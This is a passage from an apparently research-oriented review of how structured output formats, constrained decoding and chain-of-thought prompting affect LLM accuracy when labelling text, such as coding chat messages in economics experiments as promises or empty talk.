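Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a record but not its contents. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks each. Each model's outputs matched the schema on 11 to 14 tasks without constraints and on all 14 with them. Some errors disappeared, such as prices written as text instead of numbers.

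Other errors remained. One task required a web search and an email, but Qwen3-0.6B requested only the search, and its output was valid because the schema required at least one action. Llama-3.2-1B requested both and got full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.". A required "reasoning" field can contain equally meaningless text, and a label from the permitted list can be wrong.

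Software can check several things before it stores a record:

- The response is complete and matches the schema. This is worth checking even with enforcement, because *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) found that enforcement tools don't support every schema feature.
- The reasoning comes before the label in the raw text.
- The quoted evidence appears word for word in the message.
- The reasoning field is not empty or implausibly short.

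None of these checks can determine whether "I'd probably go all in" is a promise. A person should read the records labeled "unclear" and a random sample of the others, since confident mistakes won't be labeled "unclear".

If a record fails a check, the software can send the message again, but it should keep the failed response and count the attempts. Otherwise, the researcher can't tell from the final data set which messages led to failed checks. The stored record should also include the raw response and the versions of the prompt, codebook and schema. If the researcher later changes what counts as an amount, they can use these details to find the labels that need to be rerun.

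### One code per call or several

The chat labels are mutually exclusive, so one call can choose between them. The nine Du Bois codes can overlap, and Dunivin compared a single prompt for all nine with a separate prompt for each. GPT-4 explained its decisions in both cases, and the average kappa was 0.68 with separate prompts and 0.60 with the combined prompt. Four codes accounted for the whole gain, and the other five changed little.

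A combined prompt is longer, and Dunivin found that models follow shorter task descriptions more faithfully. In a combined response, the model also generates each decision with the earlier ones in its context, so a mistake in one can affect later ones. Separate calls avoid this but send every passage nine times. They can also produce combinations of decisions that make no sense, which the software then has to detect.

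Newer models may handle long codebooks better than the November 2023 version of GPT-4 that Dunivin used. A compromise is to start with one call for all the codes, compare it with separate calls on the reference labels, and use separate calls only for the codes where they do better.

### Pipelines that create their own categories

The chat pipeline starts with a codebook, but some pipelines have to find the categories first. *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (Gao, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes MindCoder, a tool that does this with a chain of prompts. GPT-5 first divides the text into chunks by topic, groups similar chunks and gives each group a short name, called an open code. The next prompt groups the open codes into subthemes, and another groups the subthemes into themes. Each step passes its results to the next as JSON.

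MindCoder sets GPT-5's built-in reasoning to "minimal" and relies instead on these separate steps, which let an analyst correct an open code before it affects the themes. The tool also shows the model's explanations and self-criticism to help the analyst decide what to review. In a study with 12 users, questionnaire ratings for MindCoder and the commercial tool Atlas.ti did not differ significantly, though such a small study could easily miss a real difference.

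The first prompt tells the model to keep the exact original wording. Gao and colleagues checked this by dividing the number of distinct words shared by the original and coded text by the number of distinct words in either. The overlap averaged 89.6%, but only 66.3% for meeting transcripts. They consider the lower figure reasonable because transcripts contain verbal filler. A similar figure would be worrying for chat messages, where "probably" in "I'd probably go all in" may look like filler but could decide the label.

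Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe, finds patterns in how people use Claude without requiring staff to read the conversations. It has five stages:

1. A model extracts attributes of each conversation, such as a short summary of the user's request.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones into clusters.
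3. A model names and describes each cluster, using summaries from inside it and similar ones from outside it for contrast.
4. A model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy of broader categories.
5. Analysts explore the results in an interactive display.

Clio removes small clusters and uses a model to check the descriptions for private information, though *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since questioned how well Clio's protections work.

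Clio uses written reasoning in only some of its steps. The prompt for summarising a conversation calls for an answer "with no other commentary" and supplies the first words of the response, so the model can't write out its reasoning beforehand. When the model assigns a cluster to a broader category, the prompt includes an instruction to "think step by step" in a scratchpad before answering. The privacy check requires a justification before a rating from 1 to 5.

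Tamkin and colleagues don't explain this difference, but cost is a plausible reason. They estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, of which $45 was for the first stage. At their prices, 200 tokens of reasoning per conversation would have added $25. There are far fewer clusters than conversations, so reasoning about clusters is much cheaper. A labelling project could similarly use the longer reasoning only for messages that a first pass marks as "unclear".

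### How errors compound

Splitting a task into steps makes mistakes easier to find but creates more places for them to occur. If a record needs $n$ correct steps, each has accuracy $r$, and errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{all steps correct}) = r^n$$

If each of four steps is 95% accurate, all four are correct only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. In the chat pipeline, the four steps could be finding the player's previous contribution, selecting the evidence, applying the rules and copying the result into the record.

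Errors at different steps are rarely independent, because a confusing message can affect every step. If the same 5% of messages caused all the errors, all four steps would be correct for 95% of messages. In the worst case, where no message caused more than one error, the figure would be 80%, close to the roughly 81% expected if errors were independent.

A mistake in one step doesn't always make the final result wrong. In Clio's manual reviews, accuracy was 96% for conversation summaries and 97% for each of the two levels of clustering. Multiplying the three rates gives about 90%. Yet when Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right one of 20 broad categories. The comparison is rough because the reviews used different data. Still, a summary that leaves out one of a user's requests may lead to the right category. On artificial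 conversations about harmful topics, accuracy was only 84%, partly because the model was evasive about such topics and some of the categories overlapped.

Checks between steps can reduce accumulated errors. If a check caught and corrected half of the errors at each of the four steps, accuracy per step would rise to 97.5%, and all four would be correct about 90% of the time. Removing steps that don't need a model can also help. Software can look up a player's previous contribution in the experiment's data, which should be more reliable than asking a model to find it in a transcript.

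## What a required output format costs in accuracy

A schema makes thousands of labels easy to store, but the model has to produce valid JSON while it works out each label, which may make it less accurate. The format tax is accuracy with free-form output minus accuracy with a required format. If a model labels 80% of the chat messages correctly in free text and 76% in JSON, the tax is 4 points. Published estimates range from more than 60 points to below zero. Much of that spread comes from differences in how much the schema demands, whether the model can reason before it answers, and how the researchers extracted the answers.

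### A dispute about prompts

Tam and colleagues compared free text with three machine-readable formats (JSON, XML and YAML) on five models from 2024, averaging over nine wordings of each prompt. Their results on GSM8K word problems include some of the largest losses anyone has reported:

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Free text | JSON, no schema | JSON with a schema | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
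| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 47.8 |

Asking for JSON without naming the fields barely lowered accuracy, except with Llama. Most of the loss occurred when the prompt specified a schema or the researchers turned on JSON mode. Tam and colleagues attribute the losses in JSON mode to models giving their answers before their reasoning.

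They also argue that unreadable output was not the main problem. That is true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points with the schema even though software could read nearly all of its JSON. Their argument is hard to accept for Claude 3 Haiku, because software could not read 60% of its JSON responses to these problems.

The company .txt, which develops the Outlines library for constrained decoding, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. It pointed out that the two conditions used different prompts. On the task of joining the last letters of four names, the free-text prompt described the expected response. The JSON-mode prompt said only that the model "must use the tool", without mentioning JSON, the fields or any particular tool.

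Kurt also objected to using a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answers. On one set of recorded responses from Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude and 61% with a more flexible pattern, so the extraction method alone accounts for a spread of 26 points.

Using better prompts, Kurt found that structured generation raised Llama 3 8B's scores by 1 to 4 points on all three reasoning tasks. The company behind the reply sells this technology, but a bigger problem is that both conditions in the headline result on the letter task asked for JSON, and only one enforced it. The gain from 73% to 77% is therefore evidence about the effect of constrained decoding, not the effect of asking for JSON. Kurt makes a good case that poor prompts inflated the original losses, but doesn't establish that a required format causes no loss of accuracy.

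### The prompt's share and the decoder's share

Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by running each question in three conditions: free-form, with a prompt that requested a format, and with the same prompt plus constrained decoding. If $A$ is accuracy, then

$$A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{enforced}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{requested}})}_{\text{prompt's share}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{requested}} - A_{\text{enforced}})}_{\text{decoder's share}}$$

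On average, the prompt accounted for 3.9 points of the lost accuracy and the decoder for 1.6. The tests covered six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which answered competition mathematics problems, GPQA science questions and logic puzzles in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The schemas had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer.

Six models were tested on three tasks in four formats, each with and without enforcement, for a total of 144 comparisons. Accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount in 76 of them, and fell in 72 of those. If formats had no effect, chance would produce about seven significant results. Losses were common in mathematics (40 of 48 comparisons) and logic (26 of 48) but rare on the science questions (6 of 48).

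Constrained decoding looks better to someone running a pipeline. It raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Lee and colleagues counted correct answers even when the output was invalid, which suits their question about reasoning. A pipeline that discards invalid records would lose far more from the missing records than from the 1.6-point drop in accuracy.

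Answer extraction also exaggerated the accuracy loss here. A fixed extraction rule missed correct answers inside the formatting, giving an average loss of 10.1 points in mathematics. When a language model compared the answers instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points.

The remaining loss may come from shorter reasoning. 71% of formatted responses were shorter than the free-form response to the same question, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the length changed most, in either direction. About a quarter of the correct free-form answers became wrong under a format, but this figure overstates the harm. The researchers sampled one response per question at a temperature of 1, so some answers would also have changed in a second free-form run.

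How much of the accuracy loss comes from constrained decoding may depend on the kind of model. Schall and de Melo tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have had no instruction tuning, but frequently hurt instruction-tuned models on generation tasks.

### Newer closed models

Lee and colleagues also tested four models that are available only through their developers. These are the average changes when the prompt requested a format without enforcing it:

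| Model | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 |

Only GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four models, lost accuracy when it had to use the required format. The newer models may have avoided this loss because their developers trained them specifically on structured output, or because they are larger or had better general training, but outsiders can't tell which.

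When Lee and colleagues enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON caused no loss on the same problems. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the model for JSON and that the skill did not carry over to other formats. Anyone using a closed model therefore has a good reason to choose JSON.

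Most of the gains came from the logic puzzles, where asking for JSON raised GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy by 13.5 points. The researchers read 100 cases where only the structured response was right and found that most of the free-form failures were real reasoning errors. A required reasoning field can apparently make a model work more carefully than it would by default.

### A heavy schema on hard problems

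In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) used a much more demanding schema. It asks the model to restate the problem, classify it, list every known value with its unit and role, anticipate pitfalls and check the answer by another method. Each calculation step alone has seven fields. Fan also wrote a prose prompt that asks for the same information without any required format, so that the effect of the extra work can be told apart from the effect of JSON. The test used 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH set:

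| Accuracy (%) | Chain of thought | Detailed prose | Heavy JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku's accuracy fell 8 points with the extra work and another 28 when it had to present that work as JSON. Much of the second loss came from the 2,048-token limit on responses. Haiku reached that limit in 49% of its JSON responses, and nearly all of those lacked a correct answer. Increasing the limit to 8,192 tokens cut truncation to 2% and raised accuracy to 84.0%, less than 5 points below chain of thought.

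None of GPT-4o mini's responses had hit the limit, and raising it moved the model's accuracy only from 34% to 36%. Fan proposes that keeping track of brackets, field names and quotation marks competes with reasoning for the model's limited capacity. This fits the results, but nobody has looked inside the models to check it.

The heavy schema may affect Sonnet more than the table suggests. When Fan later reran that schema, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%, while its results in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how Anthropic served the model and keeps the original figures. That is possible, but a 30-point drop in only the condition under study is a strong reason not to rely on the first result.

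Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from a mathematics competition. Its accuracy was 96.2% with chain of thought and 91.0% with JSON. It solved ten problems only with chain of thought and three only with JSON. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that requiring JSON lowers the accuracy of the strongest models.

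### Why the studies disagree about Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5 did slightly better at mathematics in JSON, while Fan found a loss of 36 points. Their experiments differed in at least three ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Two fields | Dozens of entries, nested |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Problems | 500 competition problems | 100 from the hardest level |

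Fan's other experiments show which of these matter. One of them kept the hard problems and varied the schema:

| Accuracy on the hard problems (%) | No schema | Reasoning and answer | Approach, steps and answer | Heavy schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

With a two-field schema like the one Lee and colleagues used, Haiku lost no accuracy, even on the hardest problems. With the heavy schema and their token limit, it lost about 5 points. Using either their schema or their token limit therefore removes most of the disagreement. Difficulty matters mainly in combination with the schema and the token limit, since hard problems need long solutions that leave less room for the fields. On GSM8K's easy problems, Haiku scored 96% with and without the heavy schema.

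In a third study, *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report no causal effect of the format on the share of correct answers in 43 of 48 scenarios. They tested GPT-4o on eight tasks with two-field templates in JSON, XML and YAML, and varied both the format and the persona in the instruction to see whether either one changed that share.

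The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, each judged at two significance thresholds. At the usual 5% threshold, only two comparisons showed an effect of the format. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised accuracy at joining letters from 94.0% to 97.7%. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 comparisons.

"No causal effect" here means that the test found no significant difference, which is a weaker claim than that the format has no effect. On a set of questions about computer operations, accuracy was 25% in free text and 33% in JSON, and even this 8-point difference was not significant. Still, the overall result agrees with the result for Fan's two-field schema, which also did not reduce GPT-4o's accuracy.

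### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If a model loses accuracy because it reasons and formats at the same time, separating the two should help. Fan told models to solve the problem in ordinary language and then convert the solution to JSON in the same response. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for chain of thought alone. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6% for chain of thought alone. By Fan's calculation, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and about 87% of GPT-4o mini's.

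However, the JSON in the second phase had only three main fields, so Fan changed both the timing and the schema. Haiku did at least as well with a similar schema and no delay (86.0%), so the simpler schema alone could explain its entire recovery. GPT-4o mini reached only 47.1% under those conditions, which suggests that the delay helped the weaker model.

Lee and colleagues kept the schema the same and used a second call for the formatting. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with open-weight models and worsened it in 2. Turning on built-in reasoning improved 43 but worsened 11. Some models scored higher with the second call than with free-form answers, including Olmo 3.1 32B, which scored 8 points higher on the science questions. The second call must therefore do more than restore the accuracy lost to the required format, perhaps by recovering answers that the extraction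 rule would have missed.

There is also a theoretical reason to leave room for reasoning. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, considered a grammar, or set of output rules, that permits only a finite list of answers, such as "promise", "empty talk" and "unclear". A model under such a grammar has to answer directly, and they proved that it then faces the same limits as any fixed-depth network without written steps. They also proved that a grammar of the form

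$$G_a \rightarrow R\,G$$

can restore the lost power, where $R$ is the reasoning and $G$ is the original grammar for the answer.

Their method, CRANE, leaves the model unconstrained until it writes a marker such as "<<". The software then enforces the grammar until the closing marker, after which the model is free again. They tested it on word problems with variables in place of numbers, where the answer is a formula, and put eight worked examples in the prompt:

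| Accuracy (%) | Constrained answer only | Free reasoning and answer | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| QwQ-32B | 38 | 43 | 46 |

Comparing the last two columns is fairer because the model reasons in both. Across nine models, CRANE gained 2 to 10 points over free reasoning, partly because it produced fewer invalid formulas. CRANE needs access to token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach that lets the model reason freely until it generates a trigger token.

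In the schema for the chat messages, the "reasoning" field corresponds to $R$. A schema with only a "label" field would have no place for it. When Fan asked GPT-4o for a JSON record with only an answer, its accuracy on the hard problems was 17%, compared with 59% when the record also had a reasoning field.

That experiment removed the reasoning rather than moving it after the answer. There is less evidence on the effect of field order alone, and the clearest test is still Yu and colleagues' comparison of answering before and after the reasoning. In Tam and colleagues' letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.8% in JSON mode, where it always answered first, but the poor prompt may partly explain the low score.

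*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* describes a test in which someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. With a short prompt that asked for four reasoning steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly recommended driving in all 20 trials. When the same steps were part of a long commercial prompt that also told the model to lead with specifics, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one version of the prompt and 6 of 20 with another. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car has to be at the car wash. However, this is a single question, and the long prompts differed from the short one in many other ways.

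### Labels and other judgements

Nearly all of these tests use mathematics, science or logic. The classification tasks in Tam and colleagues' study are closer to annotation, and their results look quite different from the reasoning results. Each cell gives accuracy in free text, then with a request for JSON, then in JSON mode:

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
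| Choose one of 49 diagnoses | 44.1 → 55.5 → 51.9 | 41.6 → 60.3 → 84.9 | 12.0 → 23.4 → 22.6 |
| Judge if a sports sentence is plausible | 67.2 → 80.0 → 76.8 | 79.9 → 78.9 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 73.4 → 72.1 |
| Name the type of stereotype in a passage | 72.7 → 70.6 → 78.1 | 68.6 → 70.3 → 67.2 | 65.3 → 39.5 → 74.6 |
| Name the topic of a financial text | 63.0 → 64.0 → 66.0 | 63.5 → 65.2 → 66.8 | 60.3 → 57.7 → 54.8 |

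JSON mode beat free text in 9 of the 12 cases, and its largest loss was about 5 points. The last two tasks are the most similar to labelling chat messages, and most of the differences between the formats on them are small. The main exception is Llama on stereotypes, where its score of 39.5% varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps by restricting the possible answers and that free text leads to distractions and extraction errors. JSON mode by itself guarantees only valid JSON, so easier extraction is probably the better explanation. It would also explain why the gains are largest for the diagnoses, where the software must find one of 49 names in the response. If the models also answered before reasoning on these tasks, the results fit the general finding that written reasoning adds little to single judgements, since losing that reasoning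 would do little harm.

Other results on tasks at least close to interpretation support the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on two tasks about credit records, one on checking facts and one on drawing inferences, and its accuracy changed by no more than 2 points in any format. Fan's JSON schema raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points in a single run on 100 multiple-choice law questions, but lowered it by 13 points on physics. The schema required an analysis of every option, which may be a good way to approach a legal question but a poor way to derive a physical quantity. A schema for the chat messages could similarly require the best case for both "promise" and "empty talk", although none of these results show that this would help.

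A required format can also change answers to questions that have no wrong answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used requests such as "Name a tree", for which 94% of the answers were "oak". When the prompt asked for a machine-readable format, the average surprisal of the answers, a measure of how unusual they are, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. The change was significant for only six of the 44 models individually, and all six moved towards the most common answer. If labelling works the same way, JSON might push doubtful messages towards the label the model uses most. This shift might not show up in accuracy, so it makes sense to compare the label counts too.

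A researcher can measure how much accuracy JSON output loses on the chat messages by running the reference messages in both free text and JSON, with the same codebook, the same model and a generous token limit. Small samples will reveal only large effects. Suppose that, of 300 messages, 20 are right only in free text and 10 are right only in JSON. Accuracy is 3.3 percentage points lower in JSON, but if the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 10% of the time. With 1,000 messages and the same proportions, chance would be very unlikely to produce such a split.

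## Accuracy on interpretive coding and annotation

Only a few researchers have tested whether reasoning helps models apply a codebook to texts that people can read in more than one way, as the chat messages require. One of the first studies found a clear benefit. Later experiments, with more texts and newer models, have mostly found average effects near zero, but with large gains and losses on some tasks.

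### The early gain with GPT-4

Dunivin (2024) published the first results for the Du Bois passages in *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs*. The prompts told the model to "provide a justification of why you did or did not apply the code" in two or three sentences and then list the code, but did not use the trigger phrase. For comparison, Dunivin also ran prompts that asked for the codes alone. Neither version included worked examples, and the temperature was 0.

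Each cell gives GPT-4's kappa without a justification, then with one:

| Code | Passages with the code (of 111) | Separate prompt per code | One prompt for all codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar | 27 | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.42 → 0.59 |
| Activist | 23 | 0.65 → 0.81 | 0.62 → 0.67 |
| Monumental Memorialization | 13 | 0.91 → 1.00 | 0.48 → 0.75 |
| Mention of Scholarly Work | 24 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
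| Social/Political Advocacy | 51 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Coalition Building | 9 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.13 → 0.43 |
| Out of the Mouth of Academics | 30 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| Out of the Mouth of Activists | 11 | 0.09 → 0.30 | 0.18 → 0.34 |
| Collective Synecdoche | 26 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Mean | | 0.59 → 0.68 | 0.46 → 0.60 |

With separate prompts, GPT-4 reached a kappa of at least 0.6 on eight of the nine codes when it wrote a justification, and on six when it didn't. GPT-3.5's average kappa also rose, from 0.29 to 0.34, but its kappa didn't exceed 0.55 on any code. In the journal version a year later, Dunivin still recommended asking for explanations.

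GPT-4's kappa rose or stayed within 0.02 in all 18 comparisons, so the benefit is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because about 60% of the total gain comes from the three rarest codes, where kappa depends on very few passages. If GPT-4 applied "Coalition Building" to nine passages, for example, kappa would be 0.52 with five correct and 0.64 with six. That one passage changes kappa by 0.12, more than the average gain of 0.09. On the other six codes, the average gain was 0.05 with separate prompts and 0.07 with the combined one.

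The comparison also gave the version with justifications an advantage, because Dunivin had revised the codebook's definitions in response to GPT-4's justifications, and nobody tuned a codebook for the version without them. Asking for rationales while developing a codebook is still worthwhile because they help with this kind of revision, whether or not they make the final labels more accurate.

### Small losses and erratic effects

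In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the original phrase, "Let's think step by step", on a larger and more varied collection. They took 200 items from each of five data sets in finance, law and biomedicine. All five had detailed guidelines and labels that experts had agreed on. They included the guidelines in the prompts and compared the phrase with direct answering.

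| Model | Average accuracy (%), direct → step by step | Change in finance | Change in law | Change in biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.2 → 62.6 | −0.3 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.3 → 63.6 | −1.5 | −3.8 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 → 67.3 | +0.3 | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 → 67.4 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The average losses were 4 to 17 of the 1,000 items, which could be chance for any one model. But all four models lost accuracy, and each lost some on both legal data sets, which is more telling. Still, the four results aren't independent, because the models labelled the same items. The phrase clearly didn't help here and may have done slight harm.

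The researchers also had two of the models write five chains of thought per item and took the most common answer. Accuracy was then higher than with direct answering, by 0.2 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.7 points for GPT-4o. Voting therefore made up for the loss, but it took many times as much compute.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the models misread the specialised guidelines and then reasoned from the misreading. This would fit the finding that Plan-and-Solve prompting did not reduce misunderstandings.

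Reasoning models did little better. The researchers compared o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (in thinking mode) with the best non-reasoning models on each data set. Only 2 of 20 comparisons showed a significant difference, both between Claude and models that had used the trigger phrase. Even those two results are weak evidence that trained reasoning helped, because the models also differ in other ways.

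Reading other models' reasons seems to have been more useful. In another experiment, three models labelled each item, read each other's labels and justifications, and then labelled it again, for up to two rounds. This was more accurate than taking a majority vote of their first labels. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, even when another model had the right one.

In *Magic Words or Methodical Work*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of chain-of-thought prompting had no consistent direction. They tested six open-weight models on four tasks from political science, such as rating how far a speaker in a debate of EU finance ministers approves of a proposal. One version of the prompt ended with a passage that began "I'll think through this step by step". All the versions they compared contained worked examples, so this was few-shot prompting.

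They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a model's uses of a label that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of the label's true cases that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

They calculated F1 for each label and took the average, known as macro-F1, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

The step-by-step passage had an average effect close to zero across the six models. But Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.57 to 0.64 on judging how near or distant the effects of climate change seem in a speech, while DeepSeek R1's fell from 0.71 to 0.47 on judging the tone of economic news.

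McLaren and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek R1 may have second-guessed correct first impressions. However, the news task has only two labels, so random guessing would score about 0.49. A model that abandoned some correct answers should still score higher than that, so unreadable or missing answers seem a more likely cause. The prompt asked for JSON with a single "response" field, which left no place for reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 was one of the models that followed this format least well. The chain-of-thought instruction also made the responses of the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 much shorter, so it is unclear whether the instruction made them reason more.

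### Promises, empty talk and strategic thinking

One experiment used real messages very much like "I'll put in everything if you all do". Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, took codebooks and texts from three economics experiments:

- 1,494 statements from chats in a public goods game, which annotators had labelled "promise" or "empty talk"
- 493 messages from a voting game, with labels for the player's level of strategic thinking, from 0 to 3
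- 851 messages from coordination games, with levels from 0 to 5

In the theory behind these levels, a level-0 player chooses without considering what others will do, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on.

The researchers varied how detailed the codebook was, whether they gave worked examples, and how much the models reasoned. Across all their experiments, they made about 703,000 requests to four models: GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and versions of Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters. They changed the models' built-in reasoning setting and never added a trigger phrase, so the results are only indirect evidence about zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

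The shortest codebook gave each task a one-line description. The full one had 6 to 15 points for each category, an account of the game and, for strategic thinking, the theory. GPT 5.4's results were:

| Accuracy (%) | Promises | Strategic level, voting | Strategic level, coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| One line, with reasoning | 82.7 | 35.9 | 69.3 |
| Full codebook | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
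| Full codebook, with reasoning | 73.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| One line and examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Full codebook and examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

With one line of instructions, reasoning changed accuracy by +9.5, −11.5 and +19.7 points, all significant. With the full codebook, the changes were −1.2, +1.2 and 0.0 points, none of them significant. These figures are for high reasoning effort, but no step from low to extra-high effort produced a significant improvement either.

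Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that reasoning cannot substitute for the content of a codebook. This fits the strategic-thinking tasks well. In the voting game, the full codebook without reasoning beat the one-line version with reasoning by 45 points. Without a definition of the levels, GPT 5.4 probably made up its own and carefully applied that instead of the codebook's.

The conclusion doesn't hold for the promises, though. One line with reasoning beat the full codebook without reasoning by 8.5 points, and adding the full codebook when the model was reasoning lowered accuracy by 9.7 points. The annotators may have relied more on the ordinary meaning of "promise" than on the written rules, so a model that followed the rules carefully agreed with their labels less often. The codebook's 21 worked examples raised accuracy by 14 points even when the full text was already in the prompt.

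The other three models benefited more from reasoning. With the full codebook and no examples, reasoning improved their accuracy on promises by 6.5 points (GPT 5.4-nano), 8.4 (the large Qwen model) and 9.4 (the small one). The small Qwen model also gained 10.5 points on the voting messages. But adding examples instead of reasoning raised accuracy on promises more, by 7.7, 20.5 and 15.2 points respectively. Once the prompt contained examples, reasoning no longer helped these models with strategic thinking, though it still helped with promises.

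GPT 5.4 reached 82–88% agreement with human annotators when given the full codebook and examples. The other three models scored between 68% and 87%. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives 82–88% as the range for all four models.

### What a model can't work out from the text

Codebooks contain decisions that nobody could deduce by reasoning about a text. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) had models sort the titles of bills in the US Congress into 21 policy topics. The models often labelled bills about abortion as "health", but the codebook puts them under civil rights. Both labels are sensible, so the prompt needs to specify which one the project uses. The researchers added a note about this rule to some of their prompts.

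Gunes and colleagues tested every combination of label descriptions, clarifying notes and examples, but didn't vary reasoning. The first small addition to a bare list of labels usually helped most. Further additions helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) report a more extreme case in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. They gave 19 language models a short prompt for classifying empathy in conversations where people support each other. The best macro-F1 was 31.4 out of 100, slightly below the 33.3 expected from guessing. Several of the models were reasoning at low effort, but they did no better than guessing either. In an earlier study, a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 71.6. The conversations therefore contain enough information to predict the labels, but the prompt apparently doesn't explain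 what the annotators meant by them.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated the coding in 14 political science papers with 13 language models and three trained human coders. Clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among the humans and among the more capable models.

One such decision in the chat experiment is whether a conditional offer counts as a promise. If the codebook doesn't settle this, a reasoning model has to choose an answer, and it may code "I'll put in everything if you all do" and "I'm all in if everyone is" differently. Unlike a trigger phrase, a rule in the codebook can prevent this inconsistency.

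Çelebi and Penczynski suggest a way to tell whether a prompt contains enough information. With the full codebook, reformatting the prompt almost never had a significant effect, and paraphrasing it changed accuracy by less than one point. With only one line of instructions, these changes mattered more often, in no consistent direction. A researcher can therefore reword the prompt and see how many labels change. If many do, the codebook probably leaves something out, or the model is too weak to use it. This test only measures stability, so a prompt that passes can still produce consistently wrong labels.

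### Legal analysis and classroom dialogue

A prompt can also prescribe the steps of the reasoning. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* on 1,389 Chinese legal documents about insider trading. They already asked for a complete chain of reasoning in their standard prompt. In a second version, they added a sequence of steps written by legal experts, from how the inside information arose, to who knew of it and who traded on it, to the penalty.

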